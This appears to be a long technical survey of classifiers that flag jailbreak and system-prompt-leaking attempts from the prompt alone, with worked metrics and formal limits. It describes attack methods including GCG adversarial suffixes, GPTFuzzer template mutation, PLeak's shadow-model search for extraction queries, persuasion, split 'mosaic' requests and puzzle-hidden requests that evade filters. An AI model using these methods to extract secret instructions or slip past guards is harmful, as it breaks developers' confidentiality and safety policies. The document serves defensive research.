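# Detecting jailbreak and prompt-leaking attempts from the prompt alone, at prompt level and token level

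## Jailbreaks, prompt leaking and guards that read only the prompt

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adding one token to the text, and repeating. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models. Their developers train the models to refuse some requests and give each application its own hidden instructions, but users have found ways around both. One defence is a prompt-only guard, a trained classifier that classifies each prompt before it reaches the protected model (the target model), without querying the target or using its internals. Some guards label the whole prompt as adversarial or benign. Others mark the tokens that carry the attack, so that the developer can remove them and pass on the rest.

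### One channel for two kinds of text

A typical application does very little to a user's query before the model sees it. As Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, describe the process, the application joins the query to its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), sends the joined text to a model, and relays the answer. In symbols,

p = s || u and r = f(p),

where s is the system prompt, u the user's query, || means "followed by", f is the model and r its response. Developers often regard s as their property. Of 7,165 applications that Hui and colleagues examined on Poe, a platform that hosts them, 3,945 (55%) kept the system prompt confidential. The formula simplifies. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, add conversation history, retrieved documents and the outputs of tools to the list of things an application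 puts into the model's context.

The model receives s and u as one sequence and conditions every token of its answer on all of p. This lets both the system prompt and the user's text shape the answer, but it also means that the model can copy s into the answer. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, lists among the weaknesses of language models that they follow instructions regardless of their source, with no mechanism to separate trusted commands from untrusted ones. Whoever writes u can therefore try to make the model reveal s or break the policy on what it may produce. A developer can write into s that the model must keep s secret, but the model receives that instruction in the same sequence as u.

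### Jailbreaking, leaking and injection

*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) calls u a jailbreak if the model, given p, breaks any clause of the application's security policy, either by producing disallowed content (an integrity breach) or by revealing any non-empty substring of s (a confidentiality breach). Taken literally, this definition of a confidentiality breach is too broad, since it covers any answer that shares the word "the" with the system prompt. In the narrower and more common usage, a jailbreak is a prompt written to make the target model produce content its policy forbids, and prompt leaking means getting the model to reveal all or part of its system prompt.

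It is useful in practice to separate jailbreaks from prompt leaking because they have different criteria for success. A jailbreak succeeds with any answer of the right meaning, while Hui and colleagues count a leak as complete only if the attacker recovers the system prompt word for word. When they adapted two jailbreak methods to prompt leaking, the methods recovered the exact system prompt from only 18% of the real applications tested. The inputs also differ, since a request to restate earlier instructions contains nothing that a filter for harmful content would catch.

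Leaks can also do harm beyond the loss of intellectual property. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software risks, listed system prompt leakage among the top ten risks for language-model applications in 2025. The same paper describes a flaw in the Windsurf coding agent that let attackers use what they learned from the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and extract configuration files.

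Prompt injection overrides an application's instructions so that it performs a different task. *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this hijacking and gives the example of a hiring tool that answers "Hire him" whatever the résumé contains. That answer breaks no content policy, and the attacker need not be the user, because the instruction can be in a document the application reads. Techniques overlap across all these aims, but Nayan and colleagues note that success at one does not establish success at another. Likewise, a guard's good score against jailbreaks is not evidence that it detects prompt leaking.

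### What the attacks look like

The best-known optimised attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string over several rounds. In each round, the attacker uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing a token would change the output, to choose promising replacements, then tests some and keeps the best. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these suffixes also work on commercial models whose gradients the attacker cannot see, but that they are conspicuous because they are gibberish. Later methods also aimed to make the text readable.

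LLM-Fuzzer, also called GPTFuzzer, instead produces prompts that are mostly ordinary prose, often long, with the harmful question somewhere inside. The method in *GPTFUZZER* (2023) starts from jailbreak templates written by people, many of which give the model a role or put the request inside a story. A program picks a template, mutates it, inserts a question that the model should refuse, and sends the result to the target model. If the safeguards fail, the mutated template joins the pool and may be mutated again. The version that Forough and colleagues used began with 77 templates and 100 questions.

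Attackers can also use optimisation to extract system prompts. In PLeak, an attack by Hui and colleagues, the attacker builds a stand-in for the target application from sample system prompts and a model of their own (the "shadow" prompts and model). The attacker then searches for a short query, 8 to 16 tokens by default, that makes the shadow model repeat its shadow prompt. The search at first aims only at the opening tokens of each prompt and then lengthens the goal step by step, because a model that has begun a text correctly tends to continue it. The attacker sends several of the resulting queries to the real application and keeps the text on which the answers agree. Against 50 applications on Poe, PLeak recovered the exact system prompt in 68% of cases, compared with 20% for hand-written queries.

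PLeak's search uses gradients, although Forough and colleagues describe it as gradient-free and give an evolutionary algorithm as an example of how it works. Hui and colleagues take the gradient of their loss with respect to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), use it to shortlist replacements, and compute the true loss only for the shortlist. The gradients come from the shadow model, and the attacker needs only answers from the target, which may explain the error. The error could affect GuardNet's results, because Forough and colleagues generated their own PLeak prompts. If their code matched their description, they tested the guard against a different attack from the published one.

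Finally, some attackers use plain persuasion. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort it into appeals to evidence, to authority, to emotion or past favours, and to urgency, as well as simple insistence and threats. They asked 48 master's students to attack an Italian language model in two-hour sessions and collected 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. Persuasive text has no odd tokens, and the attacker's intent may be spread over several turns that each look harmless. Attackers also encode words, split a request into innocent parts, or translate it into a language in which the model had little safety training.

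### Verdicts on prompts, tokens and sessions

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of jailbreak guards, classifies them by how much text each judgement covers. Prompt-level detection, which *SoK* calls "sequence-level", gives one verdict on the whole of u. Token-level, or span-level, detection gives a verdict on each token. Its output is a mask m, a list of zeros and ones as long as u, in which a one marks an adversarial token. The developer can delete the marked tokens or replace them with a neutral placeholder, then forward s followed by the edited u. Session-level detection judges a series of queries from one user, so it can detect an attack that no single query reveals. AdvGuard (Nayan and colleagues) does this from the queries alone.

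The literature also uses "token-level" and "prompt-level" in other senses. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in applying the terms to attacks. A token-level attack alters or adds one part of the input, as GCG does with its suffix, and a prompt-level attack rewrites the whole prompt, as role-play does. Yi and colleagues use "prompt-level defences" to mean any defences that leave the target model unmodified. None of these distinctions implies another. For example, a prompt-level detector can catch a token-level attack. A token-level detector may also be given a prompt-level attack, though it is then not obvious which tokens a correct mask should mark.

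### Four levels of access

The detectors that need the least access read only u. GuardNet, for instance, uses neither the system prompt nor any probabilities from the target. Every defender has access to u, even one who uses the target through a closed API (an interface that takes in text and returns text). Such a detector can add very little overhead. Wang and colleagues measured negligible delay and almost no extra graphics memory for Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters. A detector that reads only u can also stop a bad prompt before the target starts generating an answer, but it has no information about how the target would have responded.

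A guard can also compute some statistics with a surrogate model, without running the target. The usual one is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, which should expose gibberish suffixes. This requires running a second model, but the defender can always choose an open one. A trained classifier that uses such statistics is still a prompt-only guard. But perplexity alone is a crude test. Wang and colleagues computed it with a model of seven billion parameters and set the threshold at the highest value found among a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter let through 62% of GCG prompts and every prompt from the eight other attacks, though it also had the lowest false alarm rate of the thirteen guard configurations they ranked. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, perplexity-based detection blocked most attacks but let through only 5.77% of benign prompts.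 The two studies used different data and settings, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that no single threshold separates these attacks from ordinary text.

A detector with access to the target's outputs can test how the target reacts. JailGuard, a system by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the observation that small changes to an attack prompt often make it fail, while small changes to an ordinary question leave the answer much the same.

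1. It makes eight altered copies of the prompt, by inserting characters, for example, or by translating the text into another language and back.
2. It sends all eight to the target and turns each answer into a vector.
3. It computes the similarity of every answer to every other, so that each answer has a profile of eight similarities, rescaled to sum to one.
4. It compares the profiles in pairs by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and flags the prompt if any pair exceeds a fixed threshold. It also flags the prompt if all eight answers are refusals.

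On text, this method classified 86.14% of inputs correctly and wrongly flagged about 14% of benign ones. Many of the false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as one for group names, where the answers vary anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that checking each prompt takes one to two seconds and 3,600 to 4,000 paid tokens, or roughly a cent at GPT-3.5 prices. A service with a million prompts a day would pay about $10,000 a day. Lower prices would reduce that bill, but the target would still have to answer eight extra queries for each real one. The method works through a closed API because it needs only text. Zhang and colleagues recommend querying the target itself rather than a cheaper substitute, because a much weaker model may give erratic answers and raise many false alarms.

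One pass can be enough when an interface returns token probabilities along with the text. Candogan and colleagues feed a small classifier the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions of the answer. They found the method still useful on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which returned only some of these probabilities. Defenders cannot use it if their provider returns only text.

The detectors that need the most access read the target model's internals, meaning its hidden states or gradients. This lets them observe how the model processes a prompt, but some are slow. Gradient Cuff, a gradient-based method, was one of the two slowest guards that Wang and colleagues timed. A developer who rents a closed model can't see its internals, but the company that runs it can.

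### Scores on ten prompts and ten tokens

Suppose ten prompts reach a guard, four adversarial (A) and six benign (B). The guard gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the developer blocks everything above 0.5.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | B | B |

The guard flags five prompts, three of which are adversarial. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are adversarial, is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall, the share of adversarial prompts that the guard flags, is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67. The false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that the guard flags, is 2/6 = 0.33.

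All four numbers change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the table, the adversarial prompt scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so AUC is 0.875. A guard with a high AUC ranks prompts well, but the threshold in use may still be a poor one.

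Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of prompts. Adding more benign prompts of the same kind lowers both, even though the guard has not changed. The formula for F1 also varies between papers. Candogan and colleagues compute it from rates rather than counts, which amounts to assuming equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. On the ten prompts above, their version gives 0.72 instead of 0.67.

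For example, a guard might mark tokens 5 to 9 of a ten-token prompt whose last four tokens are an adversarial suffix.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The counts are the same as before (three hits, two false alarms, one miss), so precision, recall, F1 and false positive rate are also the same, but they are now computed over tokens. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Tokens 7 to 9 are in both and tokens 5 to 10 are in at least one, so IoU is 3/6 = 0.50. This is lower than F1 but carries the same information, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1) for any one set of counts.

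However, the errors have different consequences at the two levels. A false positive on a prompt turns away a legitimate user. In the token example, a developer who deletes the marked tokens is left with tokens 1 to 4 and token 10. The user's request has lost its last two tokens, and part of the attack still reaches the model.

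## Formal arguments about what a prompt alone can reveal

Forough and colleagues define a prompt u as a jailbreak if the model f, given the system prompt s followed by u, produces an answer f(s || u) that breaks some clause of the policy. They want GuardNet to flag exactly these prompts. But GuardNet receives only u, not f, s or the policy, so it can't evaluate the definition. Its developers have to train it on a stand-in, roughly "u looks like an attack".

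The stand-in and the definition can disagree in both directions. If a user pastes in a well-known jailbreak template and the model refuses, the answer breaks no clause, so by the definition the prompt is not a jailbreak and a guard that flags it makes an error. Few developers would mind that error, since they want to know about failed attempts too. The opposite case is worse for them, where an innocent-looking question draws out something confidential in s. The correct label can also change while u stays the same, if the developer edits s or switches to a new model.

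### One prompt in many applications

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how it decides who gets a refund. In some shops, the system prompt tells the model to explain the refund rules to anyone. In others, it tells the model to keep the rules secret, but the model reveals them when asked. If 100 shops use the same guard and the question causes a leak in 30 of them, the question is adversarial in a share q = 0.3 of deployments. A guard that reads only the question, u, must treat it the same way in all 100 shops. Flagging it causes 70 false alarms, and passing it causes 30 leaks.

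In general, such a guard errs in at least min(q, 1 − q) of the deployments. Randomising does not help, because a guard that flags u with probability r has an expected error of r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q, which lies between q and 1 − q. Over all traffic, the error rate is at least the average of min(q, 1 − q), with each prompt weighted by how often users send it. More training data or a larger classifier cannot lower this bound.

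The developer's better choice also depends on how bad a leak is compared with a false alarm. If a leak is c times as bad, flagging does less expected harm whenever q > 1/(1 + c). With c = 9 the threshold is 0.1, so the guard should flag the refund question, even though this turns away customers in 70 shops that had nothing to hide.

The error floor is low for prompts that nearly all applications would treat the same way, such as a question about the boiling point of water. It is higher for prompts whose harm depends on the setting. Such prompts are probably more common in prompt leaking than in jailbreaking, because system prompts differ more between applications than content policies do.

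Whether a text is a prompt injection may depend on a fact that is not stored anywhere in the computer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An agent that handles the mail should act on the email if that statement is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. In what they call an informal argument, they claim that an attacker can always supply a false statement that would justify the action if it were true. A defender who rejects all such statements also rejects the true ones.

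They also ran an experiment with 4,200 pairs of emails to an automated assistant. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, given only the email, distinguished the two kinds with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the clause is in the text and a classifier trained on such pairs could presumably learn to detect it. The classifier still could not determine from the email whether the user had really given the authority.

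### Fitting a guard to one application

The floor drops to zero for a guard that protects only one application, if f, s and the policy are fixed and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Every u then has a single correct label, so q is either 0 or 1. The developer can find the labels by sending prompts to the application and checking the answers, and can use them to train a guard that reads only u when it runs.

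This is a good reply to the argument about f and s, but it has drawbacks. The developer must check the labels again after every change to the model or system prompt, and a company that sells one guard to many customers can't do this for each of them. Most applications also sample their answers at random, so the same prompt may lead to a policy violation on some runs and not on others. Fitting the guard also can't reveal whether the head of department approved the refund.

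The guard could also read s. Forough and colleagues exclude this option because s must never leave the secure boundary, but that objection depends on where the guard is deployed. A guard on the same server as the application could read s without exposing it.

Fixing the application makes the label a function of u alone. It does not make that function easy to compute.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

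For some models, no fast filter can compute the label reliably. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this even for filters whose developers may query the model freely during training. They make three main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Most prompt-only guards do, since a developer who could afford a guard as large as the target would have little reason to keep an untrusted target.
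- Innocent prompts are varied, and a simple program can generate them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that the sender can make quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

In the standard time-lock puzzle, the solver must square a number r t times in a row and find the remainder when the result is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. For r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder at each step, and gets 16. The sender knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut still takes moments, but no one knows a fast method that works without the primes.

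The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt.

1. The program that generates innocent prompts uses random bits to choose its words.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the solution of a puzzle as the key, and feeds the puzzle and the encrypted request to the program in place of the random bits. They look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the program produces what looks like another innocent prompt.
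3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues construct the model in step 3. They show that for any model M, there is another model, M′, that behaves like M on almost all innocent prompts but also contains the decoding routine. The theorem therefore rules out a general method that yields a good fast filter for every possible model, but it does not imply that any model now in use lacks such a filter. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that existing models contain such a routine.

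The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary attacks are hard to detect, because its proof needs adversarial prompts with almost exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. GCG suffixes are gibberish, and many role-play templates are long and distinctive, which gives a classifier features to learn. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against far more powerful filters, but those assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or a public key of the model's own.

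### Undecidable programs and divided requests

A different obstacle arises when a policy forbids programs that behave in certain ways, as malware does. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program H, one can write a second program that runs H and then does something forbidden. The second program misbehaves only if H finishes, so a perfect detector of misbehaviour could also identify which programs finish, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

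A guard that must judge every prompt containing a program will therefore get some wrong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are finite, but they cite virus detection as a sign that the problem remains hard in practice. The theorem also concerns the worst case and gives no error rate. A guard could avoid all misses by blocking any code it can't analyse, but this would produce more false positives. The argument has little bearing on a role-play template wrapped around a plainly worded question.

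Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a model's outputs cannot be filtered by meaning if users can have the answers encoded in ways unknown to the filter. They note that this theorem does not rule out filtering inputs.

Their most practical argument concerns what they call mosaic prompts. A user asks for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations, then assembles them. Each part has ordinary uses, so a guard can be right to pass every prompt, and the user still gets the program. A token-level mask does no better than a prompt-level verdict, because no prompt contains a token worth marking. A session-level guard might connect the parts if they all came from one account.

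The attack works only if the user knows how to divide the task and combine the results. In the extreme case, a user could ask for a forbidden text letter by letter, but they would already have to know the text, so the model would add nothing. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

### Editing a prompt instead of blocking it

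A developer who applies a mask forwards an edited prompt D(u) in place of the original prompt u. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study such functions in *The Defense Trilemma*, with proofs checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They prove that if D leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, then it must give the same output for two different prompts. If u is unsafe, its edited version D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged and D(D(u)) = D(u). The prompts u and D(u) therefore have the same output, even though they are different prompts, since one is unsafe and the other is safe.

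Bhatt and colleagues infer that the target can't tell whether the text it receives was originally an attack, so any logging or detection has to happen before the edit. How much this matters depends on the edit. If the guard deletes a suffix, the remaining text may be a sentence many users would type, with no trace of the attack. If the guard inserts a placeholder, the only safe prompt sure to produce the same edited text is one that already contained the placeholder, which few people would write. The target could then still be told that something is missing.

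The trilemma of the title is a stronger claim about a narrower class of defences: continuous functions D, for which a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the result. If the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), no continuous D can leave all safe prompts unchanged and also make every prompt safe. Bhatt and colleagues introduce input classifiers as one example of the defences they have in mind, but their list of exceptions includes discrete classifiers and systems that may reject a prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a guard that blocks prompts. It also seems not to cover a mask that either keeps or deletes a token, since the change from one to the other is a jump.

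Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit prompts, and connect them with watermarks, which are hidden signals in text. If a suitable watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful request hidden in the same way can survive them too. The argument again requires a specially constructed model.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers defenders a guarantee. Its procedure, erase-and-check, builds on any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It handles an adversarial suffix of at most d tokens as follows.

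1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts as harmful.

Suppose the filter detects a harmful request P, and an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens or fewer. One of the shortened texts is then P itself, so the procedure flags the prompt whatever the suffix is. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under such attacks as the filter catches without an attack. A developer can measure the filter's share without generating any adversarial prompts.

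Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to act as a filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. However, those requests came from the same collection as the training ones, and a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. The guarantee is useful because the small filter is easy to defeat without it. When they adapted GCG to attack the filter directly, suffixes of 20 tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

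The procedure extends to a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, and to single tokens scattered throughout it, but the number of texts to check grows quickly. The table gives the number for a ten-token prompt with d = 3, and for a 15-token request (about the average in Kumar and colleagues' data) with 20 adversarial tokens added.

| Attack covered | What the procedure deletes | 10 tokens, d = 3 | 35 tokens, d = 20 |
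|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | The last 1 to d tokens | 4 | 21 |
| One inserted block | Every block of up to d tokens | 28 | 511 |
| Scattered tokens | Every set of up to d tokens | 176 | About 29 billion |

Running the small filter on one graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens. A role-play template may put hundreds of tokens on each side of the request, which makes two long blocks and billions of combinations to check.

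The guarantee also requires the prompt to contain the original request word for word. If the attacker translates, encodes or rephrases the request, no deletion will recover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the short queries that PLeak finds, since they need not contain a harmful request.

The other drawback is false positives, since one false alarm among all the texts flags a benign prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each text with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the procedure would flag 2% of benign prompts with 21 texts and 40% with 511. The increase is smaller in practice because the texts overlap heavily and their errors are correlated. To limit false positives, Kumar and colleagues also trained the small filter on shortened versions of safe prompts. It then passed 98.3% of safe prompts (118 of 120) when the procedure covered blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2, without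 such training, got worse so quickly that they stopped at 12 tokens. The safe prompts were all short requests written by ChatGPT, with at most 33 tokens, so these figures are weak evidence of how the procedure would handle long or sensitive ones.

The guarantee makes some false alarms unavoidable. Suppose the policy forbids advice on picking locks, and a user asks "How do I pick a lock screen photo?" Without its last two words, this is a forbidden question. The procedure has to flag it because it is guaranteed to catch the forbidden question followed by *any* short suffix, including one that makes it innocent. If the filter were trained to pass the shortened text, it would also pass the real question about locks.

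Kumar and colleagues propose versions that need less computation but give up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened texts caught more than 90% of GCG prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. Another version deletes one token at a time, choosing the deletion that gives the text the highest harmfulness score from the filter, and caught over 94%.

The deleted tokens could in principle serve as a mask, but removing them leaves the harmful request in its plainest form. A developer who forwards that request relies on the target model to refuse it, whereas a verdict on the whole prompt lets the developer block it.

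### An error bound for new prompts

Erase-and-check comes with a guarantee for the worst case. Kaul, Saibewar and Babar (2025), in *Beyond Mere Token Analysis*, instead give a bound on a filter's average error. Their filter turns each prompt into a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. The points are tokens, and the links join tokens that are near each other in the text or similar in meaning. The filter then measures how different two hypergraphs are and classifies prompts with a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The bound is

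error ≤ O((2 − 2 exp(−4γr²)) / (μ²m)),

where m is the number of training prompts, μ is the margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples), r measures how spread out the training prompts are, and γ sets how fast the similarity of two prompts falls with distance. The O hides a constant factor. "Error" here means leave-one-out error: train on all prompts but one, test on that one, and average over every choice of the prompt left out.

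The argument starts from an older bound by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, R²/(μ²m) up to a constant, where R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the training data in the space where the classifier draws its boundary. Two prompts at distance d have similarity exp(−γd²), so their squared distance in that space is 2 − 2 exp(−γd²). No two training prompts are more than 2r apart, so setting d = 2r gives the numerator of the bound.

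A wider margin or more data lowers the bound, but it may still be too loose to use. Kaul and colleagues recommend setting γ between 0.1/r² and 1/r², which puts the numerator between 0.66 and 1.96. Their main dataset has 700 prompts, 560 of them for training. With a numerator of 1.96 and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound exceeds 100% whenever the margin is below about 0.06.

The proof also has some gaps. It takes R to be at most half the largest distance between two points, which is false for an equilateral triangle, though correcting this changes only the constant. More seriously, it assumes that a similarity of the form exp(−γd²) corresponds to a space of the required kind for this measure of distance, which is not true for every measure. Vapnik's bound in its usual form requires a boundary that separates the training examples perfectly, but Kaul and colleagues use a training method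 that tolerates mistakes.

Even if these gaps were filled, the bound would apply only to new prompts from the same source as the training data. Kaul and colleagues present it as a guarantee for "novel and unseen" prompts, but a new kind of attack would come from a different source. In their tests, accuracy was 91.23% on an ordinary split of the data and ranged from 77.63% to 95.2% on kinds of persuasion left out of training.

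## Benchmark experiments on whole-prompt verdicts

Most prompt-only guards come with no guarantee. Their developers collect prompts, label each one adversarial or benign, train a classifier on some of them and count its errors on the rest. Published scores are often above 90%. These scores are more informative when the test prompts differ more from the training prompts, but in several benchmarks the two sets differ very little.

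### Text encoders with a classification head

The simplest trained guard is a pretrained text encoder with a small classifier on top. An encoder is a neural network that turns each token into a vector representing its meaning in context. Widely used encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, with tasks such as predicting hidden words. Because they already represent language well, a developer may need only a few thousand labelled prompts to adapt one into a guard.

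Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a typical guard of this sort on 4,212 prompts.

1. The encoder processes up to 256 tokens of each prompt and produces a vector for every token, including a special token at the start of the text.
2. A small layer turns the vector of the special token into h, which serves as a summary of the whole prompt.
3. A linear layer computes two scores, called logits, one for each class: z = Wh + b. The weights W and b start at random.
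4. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For the malicious class, p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)).
5. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. It adjusts W, b and all the encoder's own weights to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next 16 prompts. It goes through the data twice.

Logits of −1 for benign and 2 for malicious, for example, give p₁ = 0.95. The loss is then 0.05 if the prompt is malicious and 3.05 if it is benign, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights. After training, the guard only computes p₁ and compares it with a threshold, which Akhi set at 0.5.

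Meta built Prompt Guard 2 in much the same way, on a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. People labeling training data can mostly apply this definition by reading the prompt, which is not true of GuardNet's definition of a jailbreak.

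Meta also added a term to the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 5 and 8 give the same loss as −1 and 2. The new term depends on their size, through a quantity called energy. Energy is usually defined as E = −ln(exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)), which is −8.05 for logits of 5 and 8 and −2.05 for −1 and 2. The term penalises large negative energies on benign prompts, to discourage the network from overfitting to the benign examples in its training data.

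On a private benchmark with data from sources outside the training set, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2%. The two versions were much closer on AUC, which also reflects thresholds with far more false positives: 0.998 for the new version and 0.987 for the first. Meta attributes the higher recall to the new loss, but the training data also grew between the two versions, and the model card reports no test that separates the effects.

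Measurements from outside Meta vary. *prompt guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, lists a recall of 97% on attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from a model. It also lists an F1 of 0.24 on an injection dataset from the company deepset, which means precision or recall was at most 24%. The F1 may be low because many of the injections in that dataset do not fit Meta's narrow definition.

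Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and check each one. As with erase-and-check, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. In its developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta also recommends training the classifier further on data from the application it will protect.

Encoder classifiers compare well with other defences. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a BERT model that learned both the text features and the classifier recognised known jailbreaks better than every other combination of features and classifier tested. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that classifiers based on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which take up 371 to 548 megabytes of memory, outperformed guards that need much more computation.

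The same benchmark shows why scores are hard to compare across test sets with different shares of attacks. In one of its tests, BERT had an accuracy of 96.2% but an F1 of only 0.58, with precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.75. These figures imply that about 3.5% of the prompts were attacks, so labeling every prompt benign would have been slightly more accurate, at about 96.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a classifier with the same error rates would have an F1 of about 0.84. GuardNet's high F1 scores come from balanced test sets.

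### Turning a prompt into a graph

GuardNet also starts from a pretrained encoder but puts a different network on top. Forough and colleagues argue that attacks leave traces in the relations between words, including words far apart, so they turn each prompt into a graph, a set of points with links between them, and train a classifier on these graphs.

The points are tokens. Each begins with a vector from Longformer, an encoder that can read up to 4,096 tokens because each token attends only to the tokens in a window around it. Attention is the mechanism by which an encoder mixes information between tokens, and the attention weight A_ij measures how much token j contributes to the new vector of token i. Longformer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, one for each "head", and GuardNet averages them:

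H = Longformer(x) and A = (A⁽¹⁾ + A⁽²⁾ + … + A⁽ᴹ⁾) / M,

where x is the prompt, H contains one vector per token, and M is the number of heads. Forough and colleagues freeze Longformer, which means that training never changes its weights.

The links come from three sources:

- **Word order.** Each token has links to and from its neighbours: (i, i+1) and (i+1, i).
- **Attention.** Each token i has links to the k tokens with the largest weights in row i of A, with k = 32. The algorithm omits links from a token to itself and links longer than a set window.
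- **Grammar.** A parser links each word to the word it depends on, for example a subject to its verb.

The full set of links is the union of the three, E = E_seq ∪ E_att ∪ E_dep. The table shows the graph for the sentence "The plot never quite works". S stands for word order (sequence), A for attention and D for grammatical dependency. Each row lists the links from one word. The attention links are invented for illustration and use k = 1 to keep the graph small.

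| From / to | The | plot | never | quite | works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | | S, D | | | A |
| plot | S, D | | S | | D, A |
| never | | S | | S | D, A |
| quite | | | S, A | | S, D |
| works | | D, A | D | S, D | |

Grammar links "plot" to its verb, three words later, and attention adds a link from "The" to "works". The graph contains 13 of the 20 possible links.

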